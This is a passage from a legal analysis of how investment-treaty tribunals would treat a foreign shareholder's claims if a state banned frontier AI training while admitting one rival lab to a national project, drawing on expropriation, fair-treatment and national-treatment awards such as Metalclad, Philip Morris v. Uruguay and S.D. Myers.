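If S can bring its claim, it must then show that H broke one of the treaty's promises. Expropriation is the natural first claim, since S complains that H destroyed most of the value of what S owned, but it is hard to win against a state that has only regulated.

H has not expropriated anything directly, since L still owns its chips and models and S still owns its shares. S would have to argue that the ban was an indirect expropriation, and most of the law on that subject comes from disputes about landfills, chemicals, banks and cigarettes.

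### How tribunals test for indirect expropriation

Older treaties tend to mention indirect expropriation without defining it, so tribunals have developed a test award by award. A tribunal usually begins by identifying the investment, which can decide the case because a narrow definition makes a total loss easier to show. A company that has to close one of its ten shops has lost all of that shop but only a tenth of its business.

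The tribunal then considers how much value, use or control the investor has lost. Most tribunals require a substantial deprivation, but they have never agreed on a percentage. In *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2007), the tribunal thought that a 5% fall in value would not be enough and that 95% probably would, which leaves it unclear whether a loss of, say, 70% would qualify.

The loss must also be lasting. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), Canada closed its border to exports of a hazardous waste for about sixteen months, which stopped an American company from treating the waste in Ohio. The company won on other grounds, but the tribunal found no expropriation because Canada had only delayed the company's opportunity. A temporary cap on training, like the one Finke recommends, would raise the same issue. H would call the cap a delay, and S would reply that a lab can lose its staff and customers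 in sixteen months.

Finally, the tribunal has to decide whether the measure is ordinary regulation, which a state may adopt without paying compensation. Tribunals disagree about this more than about any other part of the test.

### Whether the state's purpose matters

On one view, whether a measure is an expropriation depends only on its effect on the investor. Lawyers often cite *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* for this. In 1978 Costa Rica expropriated a property of more than 15,000 hectares to enlarge a national park. *The Santa Elena Case* (Juster 1999), written by one of the landowner's lawyers, describes the 22-year dispute that followed. In *Compania del desarrollo de Santa Elena, S.A. v. Republic of Costa Rica* (ICSID 2000), the tribunal started from the principle that a state owes compensation even for a lawful expropriation. It held that Costa Rica's environmental purpose did not change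 this, and awarded $16m. But both sides had accepted that Costa Rica expropriated the land, so the tribunal only had to decide the compensation. The case is therefore weak authority on whether a regulation amounts to an expropriation.

*Metalclad v. Mexico* is better authority because the parties did dispute that point. Metalclad, an American company, built a hazardous waste landfill in the Mexican municipality of Guadalcázar after federal officials had assured it that it had the necessary permits. The municipality then refused a construction permit, and the state governor later issued a decree making the area an ecological reserve. The landfill never opened. In its ICSID award (2000), the tribunal defined expropriation to include "covert or incidental interference" that deprives an owner of the use or expected benefit of property "in whole or in significant part". It saw no need to examine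 the motive for the decree.

Metalclad claimed $90m and won $16.7m, according to UNCTAD's *Metalclad v. Mexico*. The award was roughly what the company had spent on the project, according to *Metalclad v. Mexico* from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation. A court in British Columbia, the legal seat of the arbitration, later set aside part of the award. But Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, reports that the judge upheld the finding that the ecological decree amounted to an expropriation.

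The words "in significant part" would help S, since 70% is a significant part. However, Metalclad had lost the use of its entire landfill, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether a smaller loss would be enough.

The opposing view is the police powers doctrine, under which good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose is not expropriation. Its strongest statement is in *Methanex v. United States*. Methanex was a Canadian producer of methanol, an ingredient of the petrol additive MTBE. In March 1999 California ordered an end to the use of MTBE, which had been leaking into drinking water, and Methanex claimed about $970m. In 2005 the tribunal rejected every part of the claim. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in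 that way.

Mann, in *The Final Decision in Methanex v. United States*, took this to mean that such regulations will "almost never" count as expropriation. He was the lead author of IISD's written submission to the tribunal, so he had reason to welcome the result. But his reading fits the wording, because the *Methanex* rule does not refer to the size of the loss. Even an investor that lost its entire investment could be denied compensation.

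*Saluka v. Czech Republic* shows that a state can destroy the value of an investment through regulation without expropriating it. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group, held about 46% of a large Czech bank. The government rescued other big banks from their bad loans but not this one. After a run on the bank in 2000, the central bank placed it in forced administration, and within days the administrator transferred its business to a competitor. Saluka's shares became practically worthless. The tribunal held in March 2006 that the state had not breached the treaty's article on expropriation, as Brawn reports in *Saluka Investments BV (The Netherlands) v. The Czech Republic*. It reasoned that the central bank had acted as a regulator could reasonably act towards a failing bank. Saluka did win under the article on fair treatment, largely because of the unequal rescue. The tribunal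 also admitted that international law had not yet drawn a clear line between regulation and expropriation.

A third group of tribunals weighs the investor's loss against the public interest. The model is *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), another landfill case. Tecmed, a Spanish company, needed a licence to operate a site near Hermosillo, and the federal environmental agency refused to renew it after residents protested. In a passage reproduced by Trans-Lex, a database of international commercial law, the tribunal first considered whether the refusal had "radically deprived" Tecmed of the economic use of its investment. After finding that it had, the tribunal considered whether the refusal was proportionate. It concluded that the company's breaches of its permit were minor, that the site posed no serious danger to health, and that the agency had mainly responded to local political pressure. Legal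 Wires' *Case Study* puts the damages at $5.5m.

The *Tecmed* tribunal also thought it relevant that foreign investors cannot vote for the governments that regulate them, and may have to bear more than their share of the cost. S could make the same argument about a ban adopted by H's parliament. H might answer that L's domestic shareholders, who do vote, own most of the company and suffered the same percentage loss.

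### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

Nearly all these arguments came up again when Philip Morris sued Uruguay over its tobacco laws. *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A* (ICSID, 2016) is probably the closest precedent for a safety rule that reduces the value of a private business without closing it. Philip Morris owned a Uruguayan cigarette maker, Abal, through a Swiss company, and brought the case in 2010 under a 1988 treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The tribunal decided the claim on the merits, unlike the group's claim against Australia, which failed because of a late restructuring.

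Philip Morris challenged two rules. The first was the single-presentation rule of August 2008, which let a manufacturer sell only one version of each brand. Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild", and manufacturers had replaced them with colours, so Marlboro Light became Marlboro Gold. The government believed smokers still thought some versions were safer than others. Abal had to withdraw seven of the thirteen versions it sold across six brands, including Marlboro Gold, which had brought in more than 10% of its sales.

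The second rule, from June 2009, increased the size of health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each packet. Abal had to fit its brand names and logos into the remaining 20%.

Philip Morris asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw both rules or, failing that, to award it at least $22.3m plus interest. S's loss of $3.5bn is more than 150 times that amount.

#### The expropriation claim

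Uruguay's most ambitious defence was that there was nothing to expropriate. It argued that a trademark entitles its owner to stop others from using the mark but gives the owner no right to use it. The tribunal accepted this description of trademark law but rejected the defence. It held that trademarks were property and that a state could expropriate them even though the owner had no absolute right to use them free of regulation.

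The claim over the warnings then failed quickly, because Marlboro and the other brands remained recognisable on the packets. The claim over the single-presentation rule was harder to decide, because the rule had removed seven products from the market. Philip Morris argued that each product was a separate investment and that Uruguay had destroyed seven. Uruguay replied with the example of an investor who owns thirteen buildings. If the state takes one, it has expropriated that building. But if a general safety rule prohibits the use of seven because they contain asbestos, a tribunal should consider the effect on the investor's holdings as a whole.

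The tribunal said that earlier awards supported both approaches and that the right one depends on the facts. Here it treated Abal as one business, noting that Abal had responded to the rule by changing prices across its range. This suggested that the rule had affected the whole company.

Once the tribunal had defined the investment in this way, Philip Morris could not show a substantial deprivation. Abal's gross profit was higher in every year from 2009 to 2013, except 2010, than it had been before 2008. Philip Morris itself argued that Abal would have earned even more without the rules. The tribunal held that there is no expropriation "as long as sufficient value remains", and that losing part of the expected profits is not enough.

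The tribunal could have stopped there, but it went on to consider police powers. Philip Morris had a good textual argument that meeting one condition of a lawful expropriation, a public purpose, could not release the state from another, compensation. The treaty contained no exception for public health, and Philip Morris argued that the customary doctrine covered only matters such as law enforcement, public order and defence.

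The tribunal disagreed. It interpreted the treaty in light of customary international law, and found that since about 2000 a consistent line of awards, including *Methanex*, *Saluka* and *Tecmed*, had distinguished regulation from indirect expropriation. A state need not compensate if it acts in good faith to protect the public welfare, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim. Uruguay met these conditions. It could not prove how much either rule had reduced smoking, because both were part of a larger programme, but the tribunal was satisfied that they could contribute to the decline.

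The tribunal thus made a proportionality test part of the police powers doctrine, which *Methanex* had not expressly done. It did not have to apply that test to a ruined business, and it noted the rules' "limited adverse impact" on Abal. S could therefore argue that the award does not settle how to treat a reasonable safety rule that causes an enormous loss.

#### Fair treatment, the dissent and the costs

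Philip Morris also argued that the rules were arbitrary and broke the treaty's promise of fair and equitable treatment. It had some evidence for this. Uruguay had done little research of its own on the single-presentation rule, and the records of the discussions behind it were thin. The tribunal called it a "bright idea". A local competitor had got round the rule by selling nearly identical packets under new brand names.

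A majority upheld the rule anyway. It reasoned that governments deserve considerable deference on public health and that the rule was a reasonable attempt to address a real problem when Uruguay adopted it. Whether the rule later worked did not matter. Uruguay did not have to conduct its own studies, because it could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. The tribunal used the convention as a point of reference for judging whether the rules were reasonable, even though Switzerland was not a party to it.

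The tribunal treated the 80% figure as a matter for the government, which had to set some limit and might have chosen 60% or 90% instead. The tribunal also reasoned that Philip Morris should have expected stricter regulation because it sold a harmful product, and that Uruguay had never promised to keep its tobacco laws unchanged. The treaty did not stop a state from doing something that no other state had done.

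Gary Born, the arbitrator whom Philip Morris had appointed, dissented on two points. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016), he called the single-presentation rule "manifestly arbitrary and disproportionate". No other country had such a rule, and the tobacco convention did not require it. He also considered it a denial of justice that two Uruguayan courts had ruled against Abal on conflicting readings of the same law. The Supreme Court had rejected Abal's constitutional challenge because it read the tobacco law as not allowing the ministry to require warnings larger than 50%. The separate administrative court then upheld the 80% requirement. The majority found this result unusual but not serious enough to breach the treaty.

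Born agreed with the rest of the award, so all three arbitrators rejected the expropriation claim. He did so even though he thought one of Uruguay's rules was manifestly arbitrary. S's loss is large, but its complaint is also about a general rule, so it cannot expect to win an expropriation claim merely by showing that H's ban was badly designed.

The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7m towards Uruguay's costs, plus about $1.5m in tribunal and ICSID fees. Philip Morris had spent $16.9m on the case and Uruguay $10.3m. Philip Morris therefore paid about $25m in total to pursue a claim for $22.3m. Some other governments had meanwhile delayed their own tobacco laws, so the case may have been worth more to the industry than the damages Philip Morris sought.

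### The wording of newer treaties

The treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay had nothing specific about regulation, but many newer treaties have an annex on how to recognise indirect expropriation. Under the American model treaties of 2004 and 2012, which the ICSID award quotes, non-discriminatory measures that a state designs and uses to protect the public welfare, for instance in health, safety or environmental policy, are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union defines the rare circumstance more precisely, as one in which the impact of a measure is "so severe in light of its purpose that it appears manifestly excessive".

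The American annexes also list factors for a tribunal to weigh case by case, including the measure's economic impact, its character, and how far it interferes with "distinct, reasonable investment-backed expectations". A fall in an investment's value does not by itself establish indirect expropriation.

Versions of this text apply under the American agreements with Singapore, South Korea and Oman. The Korean version has two additions that might help SK Telecom if the United States barred Anthropic from training. A tribunal may consider whether the measure imposes a "special sacrifice" on a particular investor, beyond what that investor should have to endure for the public interest. A footnote adds that investors in a heavily regulated sector have less reason to expect the rules to stay the same than those in a lightly regulated one. SK Telecom first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the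 United States had very little law specific to frontier AI. The United States would reply that the labs had been warning of the dangers and calling for regulation for years.

An older treaty without an annex may be no better for S than a newer one. The *Philip Morris* tribunal thought that the clauses in newer treaties only restated general international law, and on that view H would have the same protection without an annex. Another tribunal could disagree and cite the lack of an annex in support.

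### Whether a 70% loss is enough

In the example case, S would probably lose on expropriation. L is still worth $30bn, it has customers and products, and its shareholders still control it. The *Philip Morris* tribunal quoted *LG&E*, an earlier ruling that rejected an American energy investor's expropriation claim against Argentina. Under that ruling, interference is not severe enough if the business "continues to operate, even if profits are diminished". CMS, the minority shareholder in the Argentine pipeline company, also lost on expropriation but won damages on other grounds.

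In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), a Canadian company challenged California's requirement that it refill a planned open-pit gold mine after extracting the gold, a rule meant partly to protect land sacred to Native Americans. The company said the requirement had reduced the mine's value from $49m to less than zero. The tribunal found that the mine was still worth more than $20m and rejected the expropriation claim. Even if the company was right about the original value, it had lost a little under 60%. S has lost a larger share, but not much larger.

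S can reasonably reply that Abal became more profitable after Uruguay's rules, whereas L will probably decline. L's present models may earn plenty this year but very little in three years, once customers can buy better ones from the project. L might be more like a drug company that can sell its existing medicines but may never develop another. But investors know this too, so if they value L at $30bn after the ban, that price should already include the expected decline.

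The price could be misleading, however, because some buyers might be paying for the chance that a future government will lift the ban or that L will win compensation in H's courts. S could ask its valuation experts to estimate what L is worth if the ban is permanent and L receives no compensation. L's long-term contracts for computing power might reduce that figure considerably, and could leave its shares close to worthless even while its products sell well. S's loss would reach 95% only if L were worth no more than $5bn.

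The requirement of substantial deprivation produces odd results across the industry. A foreign shareholder in a young lab that has raised billions for research but has no products could lose nearly everything under H's ban, and would easily pass this part of the test. An investor in a large technology group with a frontier lab inside it might lose far more money but would almost certainly fail, because advertising or cloud computing would keep the group's shares valuable.

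### The shares or the right to train

S could try to avoid the problem by defining its investment more narrowly. It might argue that L had two businesses, one selling existing models and the other developing new ones, and that H has completely destroyed the second.

Philip Morris made much the same argument about its cigarette brands, and L's position has the same weakness. L would probably respond to a ban by moving chips and engineers from training to its existing products, much as Abal changed prices across its range. A tribunal would see that as one company adapting to a new rule. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), where Canada had ended the agricultural use of the insecticide lindane, the tribunal likewise compared the lost sales with the manufacturer's whole Canadian business and found no substantial deprivation.

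S faces a further difficulty that Philip Morris did not. Philip Morris owned all of Abal and owned several of the trademarks directly, while S owns shares in L, and any right to train new models belongs to L. *GAMI v. Mexico*, the case of the sugar company's minority shareholder, suggests that a tribunal would measure S's loss by the effect on its shares, whatever had happened to particular parts of L.

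It is also doubtful that a right to train exists as separate property. Before the ban, L could train large models because no law stopped it, and a state can usually restrict a general freedom like that, even a valuable one, without expropriating anything. L does own its chips, code and trade secrets, and a tribunal could treat those as property even though L has no absolute right to use them, as the *Philip Morris* tribunal did with trademarks. But then S would have to explain why chips that can still run L's products have lost their value.

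A licence would put S in a stronger position. If H had approved a particular training run and L had spent $5bn preparing for it, revoking the approval would take away something definite. Tecmed won its claim even though the authorities had only declined to renew its licence. An investor could also structure its investment to depend on training alone. If S had put its money into a separate company that existed only to finance and own L's next model, a ban might leave that company with almost nothing, and S would not need to argue about how to divide up L.

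### A general ban, a seizure and an exclusive mandate

S might lose the same amount under very different policies. If the loss were large enough to satisfy the tribunal, the result would depend mainly on how H had excluded the lab.

#### A safety ban on every lab

If H banned large training runs by anyone on its territory, including itself, the ban would resemble Uruguay's tobacco rules or California's ban on MTBE. H could present it as a non-discriminatory public safety measure. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be arbitrary in the same way as Uruguay's 80% requirement for health warnings, but H would have to choose some number. S could not win just by showing that no other country had a similar limit.

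S would do better to challenge the evidence for the ban. The *Philip Morris* tribunal deferred to Uruguay on "an acknowledged and major public health problem", documented by decades of research. There is no comparable body of evidence on catastrophic harm from frontier AI, and experts disagree about how likely it is. S would argue that the ban was a response to speculation and that H could have required security measures, testing or a licence instead, at much lower cost to investors.

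H would answer that the tribunal required only that a measure be reasonable when the state adopted it, and that a government need not wait for a catastrophe. Expert reports, incidents at the labs and an international agreement would all help H. The tobacco convention helped Uruguay even though the investor's home state had not joined it. A treaty founding a joint project could similarly help H against S, even if T stayed out, provided the treaty set out a real safety case rather than merely dividing up an industry.

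#### Taking weights or chips

H would be in a much weaker position if it took L's model weights or chips and gave them to the project. That would be a direct expropriation, to which *Santa Elena* does apply, and H would have to pay compensation however good its reason for taking the property.

A dispute from the First World War is a close parallel. In 1917 the United States urgently needed ships and requisitioned all those above a certain tonnage under construction in American yards, including some for Norwegian buyers. A government might similarly take every cluster of chips above a certain size. In 1922 an arbitral tribunal ordered the United States to pay the Norwegian claimants about $12m.

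H's best defence would be that it had removed a danger, as police do when they confiscate explosives. This defence might succeed if H deleted the weights or locked them away, but it would be much less convincing if the project used the weights to serve L's former customers.

Even so, S would not automatically win its case if H seized L's property. S would still have its shares, so it might have to show that they had lost nearly all their value. In *GAMI*, the shareholder lost even though Mexico had directly expropriated five of the sugar company's mills. S might do better to rely on L's own claim for compensation in H's courts, since any money L received would raise the value of S's shares.

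#### An exclusive mandate

The example case falls between these two, because H has seized nothing but has let R into the project and kept L out.

S would argue that H cannot call this a safety rule, because training large models remains lawful for the favoured group. The project will take over the market that L has had to leave, and perhaps L's best engineers. *Metalclad* suggests that an investor need not prove that the state gained anything, but a gain should strengthen the claim. In *S.D. Myers*, the tribunal found no expropriation partly because Canada had neither received a benefit nor transferred one to others, whereas H has arguably both received a benefit and transferred one.

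A more recent case also supports S. In *Magyar Farming v. Hungary* (2019), a foreign-owned farm lost its legal priority to renew a lease on state land, and Hungary leased the land to other farmers. The tribunal refused to excuse this as an exercise of police powers. It thought the doctrine mainly covers penalties for an investor's own wrongdoing and rules against dangers that the investor's activities create. Hungary had instead decided that other people should have the land. S could argue that H made the same kind of decision about the frontier of AI.

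H would reply that L still has its business, and that Hungary took away a right to a specific piece of land, whereas L had no right to a share of the future market. The 1934 *Oscar Chinn* judgment supports H on this point. Belgium had subsidised a river transport company in the Congo, in which it held most of the shares, so heavily that Chinn, a British competitor, went out of business. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected Britain's claim. It reasoned that customers and good business conditions come and go, and that Chinn had no vested right to keep them.

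H could also defend the mandate itself as a safety measure. If the danger is that several labs will race each other, or that thieves will steal a powerful model's weights, one well-guarded developer may be safer than five. States restrict who may handle plutonium for similar reasons, but still handle it themselves. *Saluka* also supports H, because the Czech authorities let a competitor take over an entire bank without committing an expropriation. The facts differ, though, because that bank was failing when the regulator stepped in, while L was worth $100bn.

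Much would therefore depend on why H admitted R and excluded L. If R had better security, or L had refused to meet conditions that R accepted, H could defend the choice as part of its safety policy. If H could give no reason, or if R had lobbied harder, the exclusion would look discriminatory, and H could lose the protection of the police powers doctrine and the newer annexes. To prove expropriation, S would still have to overcome the fact that L is worth $30bn. But S could make the same complaint under the treaty's promises of fair and equal treatment, which do not require it to show that its investment has lost nearly all its value.

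## Rulings on broken expectations and favoured competitors: fair treatment and discrimination

Investors often win on fair and equitable treatment (FET) after losing on expropriation, because FET concerns how a state behaved more than how much the investor lost. CMS, the American shareholder in the Argentine pipeline company, is a typical case. Its expropriation claim failed because the company still owned and ran the pipeline. But Argentina had promised tariffs calculated in dollars, in its laws and in the company's licence, when it privatised its gas industry, and CMS had bought its shares on that basis. The tribunal held that abandoning those tariffs was unfair.

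S would hope for a similar result with its complaint that H picked R over L without good reason.

### What makes treatment unfair

Almost 95% of investment treaties contain some form of fair and equitable treatment (FET) clause, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. Many of these clauses are a single sentence, so tribunals have had to work out what they prohibit. Most awards discuss four overlapping kinds of misconduct.

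A measure is arbitrary if it has no rational connection to its purpose, or if the state adopted it for reasons other than the ones it gave. The threshold is high. In the *ELSI* case of 1989, the International Court of Justice described arbitrariness as a wilful disregard of due process that shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of legal propriety. Under this test, a policy can be poorly researched without being arbitrary, as Uruguay's single-presentation rule for cigarettes was.

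When a state decides a particular company's case, due process requires it to notify the company, hear its side and give reasons. A parliament owes individual companies much less when it passes a general law.

Discrimination under FET need not be based on nationality. In *Saluka*, the Czech government breached the standard because it left one of the big banks out of its rescue and could not justify doing so.

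Legitimate expectations are the most disputed of the four. Under this doctrine, a state should not break a commitment that it used to induce someone to invest. The commitment must come from someone with authority to make it, and the investor must reasonably have relied on it. Tribunals judge the investor's expectations as of the date of the investment. S can therefore use only what H had said or done by the time S paid its $2bn, and H's later praise for L would not help.

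### Free-standing clauses and the minimum standard

The wording of the treaty between T and H could decide the claim. Britain's older BITs typically promise only "fair and equitable treatment". The American agreements with Singapore, South Korea and Oman tie that promise to the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law. GIC, SK Telecom and the Oman Investment Authority would therefore have to meet the narrower test if the United States shut out the labs they invested in. Coupang's shareholders must meet the same test in their discrimination dispute with South Korea.

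The narrower wording goes back to NAFTA. Its text required treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment", which early tribunals read broadly. In July 2001 the three member governments issued a binding interpretation. As Aceris Law's *Investment Arbitration in Mexico* (2026) summarises it, fair and equitable treatment under NAFTA requires nothing beyond the minimum standard in customary international law. The governments added that a breach of another NAFTA article does not by itself establish a breach of this one.

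In *Waste Management v. Mexico* (usually called *Waste Management II* because an earlier tribunal had declined jurisdiction), an American company had a concession to collect rubbish in Acapulco, and the city failed to pay most of the company's bills. In 2004 the tribunal said that a state breaches the minimum standard if its conduct is arbitrary, grossly unfair, discriminatory or so lacking in due process that the outcome offends judicial propriety. It added that whether the state had broken promises on which the investor reasonably relied is relevant. The company lost because the city was short of money and had not set out to ruin the concession, and because the company could have sued for its unpaid bills.

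The tribunal in *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009) applied a stricter test, holding that only "egregious and shocking" conduct breaches the minimum standard. It recognised expectations only where the state had deliberately induced the investment through something close to a contract. Federal officials had blocked the company's planned mine and later reversed their legal position, and California's politicians plainly had that mine in mind when they required companies to refill open pits. The tribunal nevertheless found no breach.

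By contrast, the tribunal in *Tecmed*, the Mexican landfill case, read an older Spanish treaty to require a state to act without ambiguity and with complete transparency. Glamis might well have won under that test, but hardly any government could satisfy it, and later tribunals have retreated from it. The *Saluka* tribunal suspected that the difference between the two standards was more apparent than real, but it still matters in borderline cases. A clumsy or poorly explained exclusion of L might breach a free-standing clause but not the *Glamis* standard, while a choice that H made to reward a political donor would probably breach both.

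Investors in L1bre, a technology company, lost under the narrow wording despite having a signed ten-year concession to replace Mexico City's taximeters and run a taxi app. They claimed more than $2.1bn after the city cancelled the project, and a tribunal dismissed the whole claim in March 2026. Mexico's government reports that the tribunal blamed the investors for the project's failure. Poncet (2026), in *Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator Charles Poncet*, thought it essential that the winning candidate for mayor had campaigned on a promise to cancel the system. H's ministers should expect a claimant to search their speeches for similar statements.

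Some recent treaties give the state more protection. The CPTPP provides that a state does not breach fair and equitable treatment merely by acting against an investor's expectations, even if the investor loses money. A Japanese shareholder in a British or Canadian lab would therefore have to show more than that the ban went against its expectations.

### Spain's renewable-energy cases

The largest test of whether a general law can create expectations comes from Spain. In 2007 a decree offered solar plants a generous fixed price for electricity over 25 years, and a government agency advertised it with the slogan that the sun could be yours. Investors built far more capacity than Spain planned for. Consumers' bills did not cover the cost, and the electricity system ran up a debt of more than €25bn. Spain cut the payments from 2010, and in 2013 and 2014 it replaced the scheme with one designed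 to give a standard plant a return of about 7.4% before tax. The calculation counted what plants had already earned, so some older plants received much less than their owners had expected.

About fifty groups of investors brought claims against Spain, most of them under the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement on energy investment. The investors have won more often than Spain, but tribunals that examined the same decrees disagreed about what Spain had promised.

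In *Charanne* (2016), which concerned only the early cuts, a majority held that a general decree is not a specific commitment, even if it applies to a limited group of companies. Without such a commitment, investors could not expect the rules to stay the same. Another majority reached the same conclusion about the main reforms in *Stadtwerke München* (2019). Spain's Supreme Court had already ruled that the government could change the payments if plants still earned a reasonable return, and a careful investor would have known this.

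The *Eiser* tribunal (2017) took the opposite view. It accepted that Spain could change its rules, but held that investors could expect the state not to dismantle the regime suddenly and destroy the value of plants built in reliance on it. The tribunal awarded the investors €128m. A committee later annulled the award because one arbitrator had not disclosed his ties to the claimants' expert. The investors therefore lost their right to the money, though other tribunals can still draw on the reasoning.

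Other tribunals took a middle position, holding that investors could expect a reasonable return but not a fixed price. The tribunal in *The PV Investors* (2020) applied this reasoning and awarded about €91m on a claim that had once exceeded €1bn.

*Masdar* (2018) is perhaps the most useful award for an AI investor. Masdar belonged to Abu Dhabi and held its Spanish solar plants through a Dutch company. The tribunal found that Masdar won even under the stricter of the two schools of thought, because Spain had written to each plant confirming the payments for the plant's operating life. It awarded Masdar €64.5m.

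S starts from a weaker position than any of these investors. Spain had published a price and a period of years, whereas H had only left large training runs unregulated, which is hard to read as a promise. The Energy Charter Treaty also requires "stable" conditions for investors, a word that many ordinary BITs leave out.

### Whether anyone promised L that it could train

S would need something closer to Masdar's letters. The best evidence would be an agreement in which H promised S or L that it would not restrict training for a number of years, or would compensate L if it did. Mining and oil companies often obtain such promises, known as stabilisation clauses. A licence for a particular training run would also help, as it would with an expropriation claim.

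Other official documents would probably support investors' claims less than they hope. A planning permit for a data centre allows L to build and operate it, but does not cover which models L may train inside. A contract to supply a ministry with chatbots commits the ministry only to pay for them. Even if the ministry broke that contract, *Waste Management II* suggests that S could not turn an ordinary commercial dispute into a treaty claim.

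Public encouragement is an even weaker basis for an expectation. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they intended to invest $500bn in American data centres. An investor could fairly conclude that the government wanted the money, but not that it had given up its power to regulate. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, presumably to prevent this kind of argument. Encouragement can still matter alongside other evidence. If H's industry minister had written to S that H would let L compete at the frontier, and S had invested a month later, a tribunal would take the letter seriously.

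H would also point to years of warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licences. If L's management had made such statements before S invested, S could hardly claim that a licensing law was a surprise. A prospectus that listed government limits on training as a risk would be stronger evidence for H, since S's own advisers should have read it.

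These warnings weaken any claim that S expected no regulation more than they weaken a claim that it expected equal treatment. Investors could learn from them that governments might restrict dangerous training, but not that H would take one lab into a public project and shut out its rival. S would do better to concede that it expected regulation and argue that it also expected H to apply the same rules to R. Researchers' earlier proposals for a joint project would not help H much either, since they are not government policy.

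### Eco Oro v. Colombia

*Eco Oro v. Colombia* shows that a tribunal can find a ban lawful but the state's handling of it unfair, and that such a finding may be worth little to the investor.

Eco Oro, a Canadian company, held a gold and silver concession next to the Santurbán páramo, a high-altitude ecosystem that stores and regulates water. Colombia decided to protect the páramo from mining but struggled to set its boundary. A 2014 resolution drew one, and in August 2016 the mining agency applied it and removed more than half of the concession. Colombia's Constitutional Court then required a new boundary, which the government still had not issued years later. Officials told the company that nobody could obtain an environmental licence near the páramo until the new boundary was final. Eco Oro claimed $696m under the trade agreement between Canada and Colombia.

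In September 2021 a majority of the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because Colombia had used its police powers legitimately. A different majority, with only the presiding arbitrator in common, found a breach of the minimum standard of treatment, citing Colombia's "arbitrary vacillation and inaction".

The agreement contained a general exception for environmental measures. The tribunal held that the exception allowed Colombia to adopt the measure but did not release it from paying compensation, according to IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021). Canada, the investor's home state, had told the tribunal that no compensation would be due if the exception applied, so both governments that wrote the clause read it more broadly than the tribunal did. *Eco Oro v Colombia how perplexed is determining quantum* (Adnan, 2024) reports that the decision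 attracted extensive criticism. Another tribunal might read such a clause differently, but H cannot count on a general exception for public safety to release it from paying compensation.

Colombia nevertheless paid no damages. In ICSID's *Eco Oro Minerals Corp. v. Republic of Colombia, Award on Damages* (2024), a majority reasoned that the concession had lost its value because of the boundary and the 2016 decision, both of which were lawful. The unfair conduct had deprived Eco Oro only of the chance to apply for a licence over the remaining area. The tribunal had asked the company to value that chance, but the company had declined and insisted on the value of the whole project, so the majority had no basis for an award. The majority also doubted that the chance had any measurable value, because Colombia could lawfully have refused the licence. Grigera Naón, the arbitrator Eco Oro had appointed,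 disagreed in *2nd Note of Dissent*.

S could face the same difficulty. If a tribunal found the training ban lawful and only the choice of R unfair, the ban might account for most of the $3.5bn loss. The unfair choice would have deprived S of a fair chance for L to be chosen. Even if S claims the full loss, it should present evidence of how likely L was to win a fair competition and what that chance was worth.

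### National treatment

*S.D. Myers*, the hazardous waste case in which the expropriation claim failed, is the classic example of an investor winning on national treatment.

Myers, an Ohio company, destroyed PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Most of Canada's stock was in Ontario and Quebec, much nearer to Ohio than to the one serious Canadian competitor, in Alberta. In October 1995 American regulators allowed Myers to import the waste. Canadian companies lobbied their government, and within four weeks the environment minister banned exports. The minister had told parliament that summer that the handling of PCBs "should be done in Canada by Canadians".

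Canada argued that the ban treated everyone alike because nobody could export PCBs. Chiasson, Schwartz and Hunter, in *S.D. Myers, Inc. Partial Award*, called this argument one-dimensional, because only companies with plants across the border needed to export. They held that Myers and its Canadian competitors were in like circumstances because they competed for the same customers, but accepted that a genuine environmental reason could justify treating competitors differently. They considered an intention to favour Canadians important but not decisive, and held that the ban's practical effect mattered too.

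Canada had a legitimate aim in keeping a domestic industry able to destroy the waste. But the tribunal faulted it for choosing a ban when it could have supported that industry with subsidies or government contracts. A majority also found a breach of the minimum standard, mostly because of the discrimination. The three governments rejected that reasoning in their interpretation the following year. The tribunal later awarded the investor about C$6m.

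Like Canada's rule, H's looks neutral because it bars everyone from training frontier models outside the project, but R is inside it. S would also argue that H could have funded R and let L continue under strict security conditions. H would answer that funding R would not reduce the danger from L's training runs, whereas Canada had little evidence that Ohio was a dangerous place to destroy PCBs.

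*Bilcon v. Canada* (2015) is about how a state applies its criteria. The Clayton family, who owned an American concrete business, wanted to open a quarry and marine terminal at Whites Point in Nova Scotia, and provincial officials had encouraged them. An environmental review panel recommended against the project, largely because it conflicted with "community core values", and the provincial and federal governments accepted the advice. The tribunal's majority held that the panel had rejected the project on a ground the law did not provide for, without warning the family that this ground would be decisive. It found that Canada had breached the minimum standard of treatment. It also found a breach of national treatment, because Canada had assessed comparable Canadian-owned projects under the ordinary test.

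The dissenting arbitrator, Donald McRae, thought the majority had treated a possible error of Canadian law, which a Canadian court could have corrected, as a breach of international law. The family had claimed more than $440m, and in 2019 the tribunal awarded $7m for the lost opportunity.

National treatment claims often fail. Vulcan, an American company, sought $1.7bn from Mexico after the government shut down its limestone quarries. The tribunal awarded about $15m in 2026 but rejected Vulcan's claim that Mexico had treated it worse than its Mexican competitors, according to Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026).

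### Choosing R and excluding L

R and L look alike from a business point of view, since both are domestic labs that compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. S would have a simple case if it owned all of L and citizens of H owned all of R.

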